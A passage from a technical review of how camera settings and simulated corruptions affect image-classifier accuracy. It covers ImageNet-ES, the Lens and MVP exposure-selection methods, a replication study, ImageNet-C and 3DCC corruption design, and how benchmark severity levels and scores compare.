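where $c$ is the width of the focus blur and $b$ the length of the smear. Halving the smear therefore divides the signal-to-noise ratio by 1.4, while halving the focus blur divides it by 2. If the scene becomes four times darker, the camera must accept twice the focus blur, four times the smear, half the signal-to-noise ratio, or some mixture of these. The only way to avoid the choice is to add light, for example with a lamp over the belt.

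Many phone and car cameras have a fixed aperture, which leaves only the choice between smear and noise.

### Measuring one cause when several act together

A photograph taken at dusk is likely to have noise, some motion blur and a shallow depth of field at once. Drenkow and colleagues point out that changing a camera setting to reduce one of these may only replace it with another. Tests such as ImageNet-C, which apply one corruption at a time, can't show how a model handles the combination.

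Drenkow and colleagues propose an audit that estimates how much each cause of a bad image, such as the lighting or the gain, affects a model's accuracy. The auditor first draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. In photography, the lighting and the three exposure settings have arrows to the image. Arrows can also run between these causes, since a longer exposure time lets the camera use less gain. The image determines the model's answer, and comparing that answer with the correct label gives the score.

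The quantity of interest is the average causal effect. For a factor $V$ that changes from $v$ to $\tilde v$, and a score $M$ such as accuracy, it is

$$\mathrm{ACE} = E[M \mid do(V=\tilde v)] - E[M \mid do(V=v)]$$

The symbol $do(V=v)$ means setting the factor $V$ to $v$ for every image, whatever the camera would have chosen. This differs from selecting the photographs that already have that value. An invented example with 1,000 photographs shows the difference.

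| Invented example | High gain | Low gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dim scenes | 60% right (400 photographs) | 65% right (100 photographs) |
| Bright scenes | 90% right (100 photographs) | 95% right (400 photographs) |
| All scenes | 66% right | 89% right |

Within each kind of scene, high gain lowers accuracy by only 5 points. The rest of the 23-point gap in the bottom row exists because the camera tends to use high gain in dim scenes, where the model is less accurate. The auditor uses the causal graph to identify which other factors to hold constant, in this case the lighting. Drenkow and colleagues then train a small statistical model to predict whether the vision model will be right, given the factor being tested and the factors held constant. They apply it to every image twice, once with each value of the tested factor, and average the differences between the two predictions.

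To check the estimates, the researchers created images for which they could measure the true effects. They generated ten random graphs, each linking five corruptions such as noise, blur and pixelation, and applied the corruptions together to ImageNet photographs at mild strengths. To measure the effect of one corruption, they set it to a chosen level and remade all the images. The estimates were off by less than 1 percentage point on average. Leaving four arrows out of a graph increased the average error by less than half a percentage point, and adding wrong arrows made almost no difference.

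The true effects depended heavily on the other corruptions in the image. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one corruption goes from absent to its lowest level. The combined results come from the three graphs that the paper prints in full, and not every graph contains every corruption. ResNet50 is an older network than Swin-B.

| Corruption | ResNet50, alone | ResNet50, combined with others | Swin-B, alone | Swin-B, combined with others |
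|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | −10.6 | −7.0, −4.8, −4.7 | −9.3 | −4.8, −3.8, −3.2 |
| Photon ("shot") noise | −19.0 | −3.6, −13.6 | −9.8 | −4.0, −4.6 |
| Impulse noise (stray black and white pixels) | −29.1 | −7.0, −12.4 | −10.8 | −4.9, −9.9 |
| Pixelation | −12.8 | −5.3, −3.9 | −9.4 | −9.1, −8.3 |

Each corruption added less harm when combined with the others than it caused alone, probably because the others had already made the model fail on the images most vulnerable to corruption. Adding up the results of separate tests would therefore overstate the combined damage.

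Pixelation harmed ResNet50 more than Swin-B in separate tests, but it harmed Swin-B more in both combinations. A developer who expects heavily compressed, noisy images could pick the wrong model by relying on the separate tests.

In another experiment, Drenkow and colleagues changed the lighting, exposure and aperture in rendered scenes of simple objects. They tested six models that divide a scene into objects. Two of them had almost the same average IoU, 57.8% and 57.5%, but changing the lighting shifted the first model's score by 12.7 points and the second's by only 3.1. For all six models, lighting had a larger effect than exposure or aperture.

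All of this evidence is simulated. Drenkow and colleagues say that public photograph collections usually lack the record of camera settings that the audit needs. Even with that record, if a camera on auto exposure always uses high gain in dim scenes, there are no low-gain photographs of dim scenes to compare with. No statistical method can supply them, so someone has to take them on purpose.

### ImageNet-ES

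Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) took such photographs for *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the ceiling lamps on and off. For the 1,000 test pictures, they used all 27 manual combinations of three gains (ISO 250, 2000 and 16000), three exposure times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 s) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16), plus five shots on auto exposure. They used 64 manual settings for the other 1,000 pictures. The whole collection, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

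The brightest of the 27 settings produces a signal about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest, so many of the photographs are almost black or almost white. The table gives the accuracy of five of the tested models.

| Model | Parameters | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of the 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
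| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

EfficientNet-B0 with the best camera setting did better than OpenCLIP-h with auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h is more than 100 times as large. So changing the camera settings can matter as much as changing the model.

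Surprisingly, auto exposure did worse for eight of the eleven models than the average of all 27 settings, even though that average includes nearly black and nearly white photographs. Baek and colleagues conclude that camera makers tune auto exposure for human eyes and that models need different exposures. They note that some of the photographs the models recognized best look too bright to a person. But this camera may simply have chosen poor exposures for a glowing screen in a dark room.

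The best setting also depended on the room lighting. Turning the lamps on changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points at a single manual setting. Auto exposure at least kept the results steadier, with changes of 2.4 to 4.4 points.

Results on ImageNet-ES also show a weakness of training on synthetic corruptions. Two common training methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, distort the training images digitally. Adding them to basic edits raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training on real ImageNet-ES photographs instead, without digital distortions of brightness or colour, gave 55.8% on ImageNet-ES and 51.8% on ImageNet-C.

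The collection consists of photographs of pictures on a screen, which are flat and don't move, so a quarter-second exposure causes no motion blur and a wide aperture leaves no background out of focus. The photographs therefore show how the settings affect brightness and noise, but almost none of the blur they can cause. On the conveyor belt, a quarter-second exposure would smear a label over 625 pixels.

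### Printed pictures and the Lens method

A screen gives off its own light, so lamps in the room affect its picture less than they affect a real object. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures on plastic banners and photographed them under six lighting conditions, which differ in the brightness of a left and a right lamp. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, contains 192,000 photographs taken with the same camera settings as in the ImageNet-ES test.

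The same paper introduced Lens, a method that chooses the camera setting for each scene. The camera photographs the scene at several settings, and the vision model classifies every photograph. Lens keeps the one on which the model is most confident:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\;\max_{c}\; P_M(c \mid x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is the photograph taken with setting $p$, and $P_M(c \mid x_p)$ is the probability that model $M$ assigns to category $c$. Suppose the model classifies a dark photograph as "seal" with 41% confidence, a medium one as "otter" with 86% and a bright one as "otter" with 63%. Lens uses the medium photograph and outputs "otter". Lens needs neither labels nor further training of the model.

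The table shows average accuracy over 12 models. For the last two rows, the setting was picked afterwards using the correct labels, which no real system could do. These rows show what accuracy a better choice of setting might achieve.

| How the setting is chosen | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES-Diverse (prints) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| At random | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
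| One fixed setting for everything, chosen in hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Best setting for each picture and model, chosen in hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beat auto exposure by more than 25 points on both collections. On the prints, however, it beat a single fixed setting by only 1.5 points. Most of its advantage there came from avoiding bad exposures, and adapting to each picture and model added little.

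The last row is too optimistic as an upper limit because it counts a picture as correct if the model gets any of the 27 photographs right. This gives the model 27 chances to make a lucky guess. On ImageNet-ES, the resulting accuracy is even higher than the models' 90.7% on the original pictures.

Confidence is a risky guide because models can be confidently wrong, as the vision-language models were in thick fog, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge this. But Lens only uses confidence to rank photographs of the same scene, which is less demanding than using it as a safety check. Confidence worked fairly well for this on ImageNet-ES. With ResNet-18, a small network, Lens scored 73.8% using confidence, but only 47 to 53% using each of four measures meant to detect unfamiliar images.

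Taking many photographs also takes time. Baek and colleagues report 2.41 seconds for all 27 settings and 0.16 seconds for the 18 fastest. These figures equal the summed exposure times, so they seem to leave out the time to change settings and read the sensor. A car at 10 m/s travels 24 metres in 2.41 seconds, so using all 27 settings suits only scenes that hardly change. Using only the 18 fastest changed EfficientNet-B0's score on the screen only slightly, from 77.8% to 78.6%, but lowered it from 39.6% to 31.4% on the darker prints.

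### Using several exposures at once

Lens keeps only one of its photographs, whereas MVP, the method in *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses several. MVP was designed for vision-language models and tested on CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions. It first picks the five photographs whose internal representations in the model are closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It then makes 64 versions of each by cropping and flipping, keeps the 3% with the most confident predictions, and takes the most common answer.

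MVP scored 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. The same tuned CLIP model scored 84.4% and 64.7% with Lens, and 52.6% and 39.5% with auto exposure. Im and colleagues attribute part of MVP's gain over Lens to avoiding photographs that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

The selection step contributed little. Without it, using all 27 photographs, the scores were still 87.3% and 66.4%, so most of the benefit came from combining the answers from several real exposures. Editing the auto exposure photographs to imitate other exposures left the scores of existing adaptation methods about the same or lowered them, as we would expect if the photographs had already lost the necessary detail.

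Im and colleagues recommend MVP for still scenes where precision matters, such as inspection. Other methods are for moving cameras. *ADEPT* (2026), which estimates distances from a single camera, scores each photograph and uses the recent scores to choose the gain and exposure for the next one. It can adjust as the camera moves and the light changes, without stopping to photograph the same view many times. *JOCA* (2025) trains a controller that sets both exposure time and gain, taking its previous settings into account to help avoid sudden jumps. It was tested in a driving simulator.

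### Does the gain survive a new setup?

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tested whether Lens would still beat auto exposure if someone else printed and photographed the pictures. They chose 20 of the 1,000 ImageNet-ES-Diverse pictures at random and printed them on vinyl. They photographed the prints in a dark room with a different camera, the same 27 manual settings and a studio lamp at five brightness levels.

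The original paper doesn't fully describe the size of the pictures on the banners, so Yuan and colleagues tried two sizes. A typical picture is about 2 cm wide on a white page in the small version and 13 cm wide in the large one. They photographed each size both with a wide view and zoomed in, which gave four setups. The table compares the results with those for the original photographs of the same 20 pictures, again averaged over 12 models.

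| Setup | Auto exposure | Lens | One fixed setting, in hindsight | Best for each picture and model, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet-ES-Diverse photographs | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |

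On the original photographs of the 20 pictures, Lens beat auto exposure by 20.6 points. In all four new setups, auto exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points. With only 20 pictures, differences this small could easily be chance, so it's safest to call the two methods equal in the new setups. It is harder to explain the loss of Lens's large lead by chance. Its 20.6-point lead on the original photographs is close to the 25.6 points for all 1,000 pictures, so the 20 are not an unusual selection.

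In the first two rows, Lens scored about the same, 49.0% and 52.3%, while auto exposure nearly doubled from 28.4% to 53.9%. The gap closed in the new setup because auto exposure improved, which suggests that unusually poor automatic exposures accounted for much of the original gap.

Yuan and colleagues noticed that the original auto exposure photographs look dark and blurry. One explanation they offer is that the camera measured the light from the whole white page and reduced the exposure, which left the small picture too dark. But auto exposure worked well on their own small prints, which also sat on a white page that nearly filled the frame. If this explanation is right, the two cameras must measure light differently. The other possible causes are print quality and focus, the lighting, and the cameras' automatic processing. Yuan and colleagues did not test any of them separately, and they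 lacked the original uncropped photographs that might settle the question.

The effect of Lens also varied by model, which the averages don't show. On the small prints with a wide view, Lens raised ResNet-50 from 20% to 33% but lowered DINOv2-g from 89% to 84%. On the large prints, several weaker networks also gained, while most of the stronger ones lost a few points. Lens may therefore still be useful for a small model on a cheap device, though this needs a larger test.

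Choosing the best exposure in hindsight still raised accuracy by 8 to 25 points over auto exposure in the new setups. Lucky guesses explain some of this gain but probably not all of it, since random guessing among the 200 categories would get at least one of 27 photographs right only 13% of the time. It seems possible to choose settings better than auto exposure or the model's confidence does.

For physical benchmarks, the differences between setups matter as much as the result for Lens. Changing only the print size and zoom, with the same pictures, lamp and camera, raised accuracy with auto exposure from 53.9% to 87.6%. Using a real camera avoids the errors of simulated noise and blur, but it adds effects of printing, framing and light measurement that are unrelated to the condition under test. A ranking of methods from one setup may therefore not hold in another. Researchers who publish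 such a benchmark should release the uncropped photographs and camera records so that others can look for the cause of any differences.

Yuan and colleagues also photographed four real objects (scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog) under three lighting conditions, including backlighting, with 288 manual settings. Auto exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. This agrees with the results for the prints, but each vision model's score rests on only 12 cases, so one case changes it by 8 points. Lens also chose among 288 photographs instead of 27, which gave it more chances to pick one that the vision model misclassified with high confidence.

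The hindsight score for these objects was 97.9%, but it is very weak evidence of how good a camera controller could be. Any of 118 dog breeds counted as correct for the dog, 12 kinds of vehicle for the cars and 3 kinds of frog for the frog. With 288 attempts per object and lighting condition, a program that picked one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random each time would score about 88%.

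## How do robustness benchmarks imitate these conditions?

Most robustness benchmarks use a program to degrade ordinary labelled photographs, because photographing thousands of objects in fog, at night and out of focus is slow and expensive. The comparison is clean because only the degradation changes. Whether the result applies to real fog or blur depends on how the program simulates them.

### The corruptions in ImageNet-C

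Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C to measure how classifiers do on average under everyday image faults, rather than in the worst case an attacker could design. It has 15 synthetic corruptions in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, photon ("shot") noise and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
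- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, so each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs appears in 75 versions, for a total of 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because doing so would make a model look more robust than it is. They supply four other corruptions, including Gaussian blur, for use during development.

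The settings below come from yamle, a software library that includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the images are typically 224 pixels wide.

| Corruption | What the program changes | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Share of the photograph left after mixing in a cloud pattern | 40% | 29% | 25% |
| Defocus | Radius of the blur disc | 3 px | 6 px | 10 px |
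| Motion blur | Spread of the smear (standard deviation) | 3 px | 8 px | 15 px |
| Brightness | Amount added to each pixel's brightness | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | Share of each pixel's difference from the average that remains | 40% | 20% | 5% |

The fog starts as a random pattern of light and dark patches. The program sets a few widely spaced points, fills in the points between them with averages plus a random offset, and repeats this at finer and finer spacing with smaller offsets. It then adds the pattern $h$ to the photograph $J$ and scales the sum back down. If the photograph contains some pure white, the result is

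$$I = \frac{J + c\,h}{1+c} = J\,t + h\,(1-t), \qquad t = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

where $c$ rises from 1.5 at level 1 to 3 at level 5. This looks like the Koschmieder equation, but $t$ is the same for every pixel, whatever its distance. If real fog lets through 25% of the light from a car 20 m away, it lets through only 0.4% from a car 80 m away. At level 5, ImageNet-C keeps 25% of both.

The light added by the simulated fog also varies from patch to patch, and in the darkest patches it is close to zero. A white lorry's pixel value there falls to about a quarter of the original, whereas real daytime fog would never make the lorry darker than the fog itself.

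To imitate defocus, the program replaces each pixel with the average over a disc around it, using the same disc size across the whole image. This is a reasonable imitation of the blur from a car camera whose lens has moved slightly, but a poor imitation of the blur from a phone that has focused on the wrong object.

Motion blur averages the pixels along a line at a random angle, with less weight towards the ends. The exact shape of the blur may differ from the original because yamle rewrites this step. The blur is the same across the whole image, which matches a small turn of the camera but not sideways camera movement or a passing cyclist.

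The brightness corruption adds a fixed amount to each pixel's brightness, keeps its hue and caps the result at 1. A stronger lamp would multiply the light from every surface, so a black tyre would stay nearly black. At level 5, the corruption adds 0.5, which turns a pure black pixel mid-grey and clips every pixel whose brightness was above 0.5. It cannot cast a shadow or light an object from one side. It never darkens a pixel, and no other corruption in the set darkens the whole photograph to imitate night.

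The contrast corruption moves every pixel towards the average colour of the photograph. If the average is 120 out of 255, pixel values of 40 and 200 become 116 and 124 at level 5. This is the Koschmieder equation with a transmission of 5% everywhere and fog light as bright as the average pixel. The contrast corruption resembles an even haze in front of a flat scene more closely than the fog corruption does.

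The photon noise setting corresponds to a physical quantity, the average number of photons that a white pixel represents. This falls from 60 at level 1 to 3 at level 5, which lowers the pixel's signal-to-noise ratio from 7.7 to 1.7. However, the program treats stored pixel values as proportional to light. A mid-grey pixel therefore gets half as many photons as a white one, although the curve relating stored values to light implies about a fifth. This makes dark areas less noisy than they should be. The photograph as a whole also doesn't get darker.

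### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity level $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

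Averaged over the five levels of fog, ResNet-50 misclassified about 54% of the images and AlexNet 81.9%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 54/81.9, or 66%. The table gives the same calculation for the other conditions. Its ResNet-50 error rates are calculated from the other two columns, which are published figures.

| Corruption | AlexNet, mean error rate | ResNet-50, mean error rate | ResNet-50, corruption error |
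|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 82.0% | 62% | 75% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 61% | 78% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% | 66% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 61% | 71% |

Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7%, but it was also more accurate on clean images, getting 23.9% wrong compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. The relative corruption error removes this advantage by subtracting each model's clean error from its error on corrupted images. In fog, ResNet-50's error rose by about 30 percentage points and AlexNet's by 38, giving ResNet-50 a relative score of 79%. Averaged over all corruptions, its relative score is 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness had barely changed between the two networks and that most of the better mCE came from better overall accuracy.

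A drop in mCE can also obscure which conditions improved. *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021) reports that first training ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, a much larger set of photographs, lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 65.8%. The corruption error fell by 18 to 20 points for the three kinds of noise and by 23 for pixelation, but by only 6 for defocus, 5 for fog and 4 for brightness. Fog makes up one fifteenth of the average, and noise makes up three fifteenths. These weights would be badly wrong for a harbour camera that often operates in fog and rarely in low light.

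### Adding distance to the corruptions

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduces image corruptions that depend on the shape of the scene. Most need a depth map, an image that stores each pixel's distance from the camera instead of its colour. The set of 20 corruptions, called 3DCC, also includes sensor noise, video compression and objects that block the view of others.

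For fog, the program applies the Koschmieder equation with the distance of each pixel.

One benchmark imitates missed focus by sorting an image's pixels into layers by their distance from the camera. It keeps either the near part of the scene sharp ("near focus") or the far part ("far focus"), blurs each of the other layers according to its distance from that part, and combines the layers into one image.

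To imitate camera movement, the program turns the photograph into a cloud of coloured points in three-dimensional space. It moves a virtual camera along a path, renders the view from each position and combines the views. Near objects shift more than distant ones as the camera moves, an effect called parallax. The movement also reveals areas that near objects hid in the photograph, so another program has to fill them with plausible content.

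A depth map covers only the surfaces the camera can see, which isn't enough to compute new lighting. Kar and colleagues therefore use a mesh, a model of all the surfaces in a scanned scene, and place virtual lamps in it. A lamp at the camera imitates a flash, and lamps outside the camera's view cast shadows. This method includes the effects of light position and shadows, which the ImageNet-C brightness change omits, but it works only for scanned scenes.

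ImageNet photographs have no depth maps, so Kar and colleagues used MiDaS, a model that estimates depth from a single image. To test the estimates, they degraded 1,280 images of scanned scenes, once with true depth and once with estimated depth. A test model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly). In a similar test on 200 images, they compared their focus blur with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program, and found a correlation of 0.80. The uniform defocus of ImageNet-C had a clearly weaker correlation with the After Effects images.

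Both checks compare one computed image with another. They are good evidence that 3DCC approximates rendering that takes more computation, but not that a model would make the same errors on photographs taken with a badly focused lens.

### How models score on 3DCC

In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested 13 classifiers on five corruptions from 3DCC and five from ImageNet-C. The table shows the accuracy of five of them. SynCLR was trained on 600 million computer-generated images, DINOv2 on 142 million images, and the other three on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. The last column shows accuracy under ImageNet-C's uniform motion blur.

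| Model | Clean | Near focus | Far focus | 3D fog | Sideways camera motion | Forward camera motion | ImageNet-C motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 64.6% | 60.9% | 58.8% | 54.3% | 50.4% | 47.6% |
| SynCLR | 80.5% | 67.6% | 63.9% | 60.5% | 54.8% | 50.1% | 37.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.5% | 75.2% | 72.5% | 70.2% | 66.9% | 64.3% | 67.3% |
| DeiT III | 84.6% | 75.8% | 73.3% | 71.0% | 67.9% | 65.5% | 70.9% |
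| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 77.3% | 75.4% | 72.9% | 69.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |

DINOv2 lost 7 to 18 percentage points on the 3DCC corruptions, while ResNet-50 lost 16 to 30. The amount of training data cannot fully explain the difference, because DeiT III was trained on less than a hundredth as many images as DINOv2 and came within about 2 points of it on every 3DCC corruption. Camera motion was the hardest corruption for all five models, perhaps only because its severity levels are stronger than those of the others.

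ResNet-50 and SynCLR were almost equally accurate on clean images, but which one handled corruptions better depended on the benchmark. SynCLR did better on four of the five 3DCC corruptions and about equally well on the fifth. It did worse on all five corruptions from ImageNet-C, by 4 to 13 points. A developer choosing between them for a moving camera would see a 10-point advantage for ResNet-50 on uniform motion blur, but no real difference on motion blur with parallax.

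Kar and colleagues found smaller disagreements of this kind when they compared training methods on ImageNet-C and 3DCC. The general trend was similar on both benchmarks, but a method that trains on noise chosen to fool the model did better than AugMix on ImageNet-C and only about as well on 3DCC. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on 3DCC.

The gap also appeared in another task, in which Kar and colleagues trained a network to estimate which way each surface in a photograph faces. Further training on ImageNet-C's corruptions lowered its error by 10% on those corruptions but by only 3% on 3DCC. Adding depth-based blur, camera motion and lighting to the training cut the error by another 9% on 3DCC and by 24% on the After Effects images. Training on uniform blur therefore transfers only partly to blur that varies with distance.

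### What 3DCC still leaves out

Errors in estimated depth cause errors in the simulated fog and blur. If MiDaS gives a thin railing the same depth as the wall behind it, the railing gets the wall's fog and focus. MiDaS also estimates relative distances rather than metres, so a fog level on an ImageNet photograph doesn't correspond to a definite visibility. Kar and colleagues say the quality of the depth data limits 3DCC's realism. They also say that the set of corruptions doesn't cover every real condition and that they didn't try to balance the number of noise, blur and other corruptions.

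Some effects happen before the camera finishes the picture, and a program that starts from the finished picture cannot reproduce them. Suppose a distant headlight fills one pixel and is 1,000 times as bright as the maximum the pixel can record. If the lens is out of focus and spreads this light over a disc of 317 pixels (the area of the largest ImageNet-C disc), each pixel in the disc still receives about three times that maximum, so the camera records a large white disc. In a sharp photograph, the headlight is a single pixel with a value of 255. Blurring that photograph spreads the 255 over the disc, which leaves less than 1 per pixel, and the headlight disappears. A depth map doesn't help, because it doesn't record how bright the headlight was.

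Synthetic blur also misrepresents noise. A real lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so an out-of-focus photograph has smooth shapes covered in fine grain. Blurring a finished photograph smooths the grain as well. This difference matters for a model that uses fine texture, and the camera's noise reduction and sharpening would also respond differently to the two images. Simulated fog and lighting leave the exposure settings unchanged, although a real camera would readjust them. Physical captures such as ImageNet-ES include these effects, but they have the problems of printing, framing and light measurement that Yuan and colleagues found.

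### Why "severity 3" has no fixed meaning

A severity level is an index into a list of settings, and each benchmark has its own list. A setting might control a disc radius, a compression quality or a percentage, so level 3 of one corruption is not necessarily as strong as level 3 of another. For each 3DCC corruption that has a counterpart in ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues chose settings that give both versions the same average structural similarity (SSIM) at every level. SSIM measures how well the local patterns of two images match.

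Becker and colleagues compare the levels without changing them. Their taxonomy sorts image faults into twelve groups by origin, with four origins ranging from the environment to data transfer, and by visible effect, such as blur, noise or a change of illumination. Fog on the road and a droplet on the lens both hide part of the scene, but fog is classed as a weather effect and the droplet as an obstruction. The taxonomy shows whether two tests involve the same kind of fault. To compare the tests' strength, the researchers apply every level to COCO photographs and measure the change from the originals.

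One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for 8-bit images is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values. A lower PSNR means a larger change, and a drop of 6 decibels (dB) means about twice the typical pixel error. Another measure, LPIPS, compares how a neural network represents the two images internally. It is 0 for identical images and rises as they become less alike. The third is SSIM.

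The table gives PSNR in dB, followed by LPIPS. ARNIQA is a program that estimates how good images look to people. The camera-fault set imitates broken camera parts and bad weather.

| Degradation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C | 27.5; 0.17 | 24.3; 0.32 | 22.9; 0.40 | 21.9; 0.46 | 20.8; 0.54 |
| Gaussian blur, ARNIQA | No change | 35.6; 0.03 | 27.4; 0.16 | 24.2; 0.30 | 21.3; 0.49 |
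| Fog, ImageNet-C | 13.9; 0.21 | 12.9; 0.26 | 12.3; 0.31 | 12.2; 0.34 | 11.8; 0.40 |
| Fog, camera-fault set | 13.0; 0.16 | 10.5; 0.33 | 10.1; 0.48 | 10.3; 0.61 | 10.7; 0.69 |

At level 3, the typical pixel error from Gaussian blur is about 18 out of 255 in ImageNet-C and 11 in ARNIQA. ImageNet-C is designed to stress-test models, while ARNIQA's levels are meant to look evenly spaced to people. By both measures, level 2 in ImageNet-C is about as strong as level 4 in ARNIQA. Becker and colleagues propose comparing results at equal measured strength instead of equal level numbers.

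Measured severity also doesn't always rise steadily with the level. ImageNet-C's fog hardly changes between levels 3 and 4 because, in yamle's code, both levels mix in the same amount of fog and level 4 only gives the pattern finer detail. ImageNet-C's elastic distortion is strongest at level 2 by both PSNR and LPIPS. Five of ARNIQA's 24 distortions left the photographs practically unchanged at every level in these measurements, so a detector could appear perfectly robust to them only because the images barely changed.

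The measures also have problems. At level 5, the two Gaussian blurs have similar PSNR and LPIPS scores, but SSIM falls by 0.03 for ImageNet-C and by 0.39 for ARNIQA. The blur doesn't explain this gap, so the SSIM figures for the two sets probably come from different settings. In the camera-fault fog, PSNR improves slightly after level 3 while LPIPS keeps getting worse.

Two corruptions with the same measured strength can also differ in how difficult they are for a model. By PSNR, ImageNet-C's weakest fog changes a photograph far more than its strongest defocus does (13.9 compared with 20.7 dB, where lower means a larger change), because fog shifts the brightness of every pixel. By LPIPS, the defocus changes it much more (0.53 compared with 0.21). Becker and colleagues therefore use the measures to describe how much an image has changed, not to predict how models will perform.

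The method needs a clean original of each image, so it can't grade a photograph taken in real fog. But physical units can describe both real and simulated effects, such as visibility in metres for fog and smear length in pixels for motion blur. If a benchmark published these values for each severity level, developers could check whether its range covers the conditions their cameras will face.

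## Does a better benchmark score predict reliability under real conditions?

Developers use robustness benchmarks to decide which model to deploy and which training method to adopt. They assume that a model or method that does better on synthetic corruptions will also do better when real light, air, focus or movement changes the image. A benchmark could rank models correctly under those conditions without predicting how many errors each will make.

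A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its error rates are far from those under real conditions. Suppose three models misread 20%, 40% and 60% of images with synthetic fog, and 70%, 75% and 80% of images with real fog. The first model is the best choice in both cases, but a developer who expects it to be right 80% of the time will find that it is right 30% of the time. Most studies of this question report the Pearson correlation, which is a perfect 1 in this example. It measures only how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, so a high correlation is evidence that the benchmark ranks models correctly but not that its error rates are accurate.

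On the evidence so far, model rankings on synthetic corruptions predict rankings under real blur and snow fairly well, but predict rankings under real fog poorly. Scores on synthetic corruptions are a poor guide to how badly models fail under real conditions, even for blur.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 image corruptions, among them all of those in ImageNet-C. For the natural ones, they used only unmodified photographs and video frames:

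- ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs, collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 categories with ImageNet.
- Two sets of video frames test a model on single frames, and then on whichever neighbouring frame it handles worst.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

A model may do well on these sets simply because it is a better model overall. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new images, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new images, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. They therefore measure how far a model exceeds the accuracy that its standard score would predict, and call this effective robustness:

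$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

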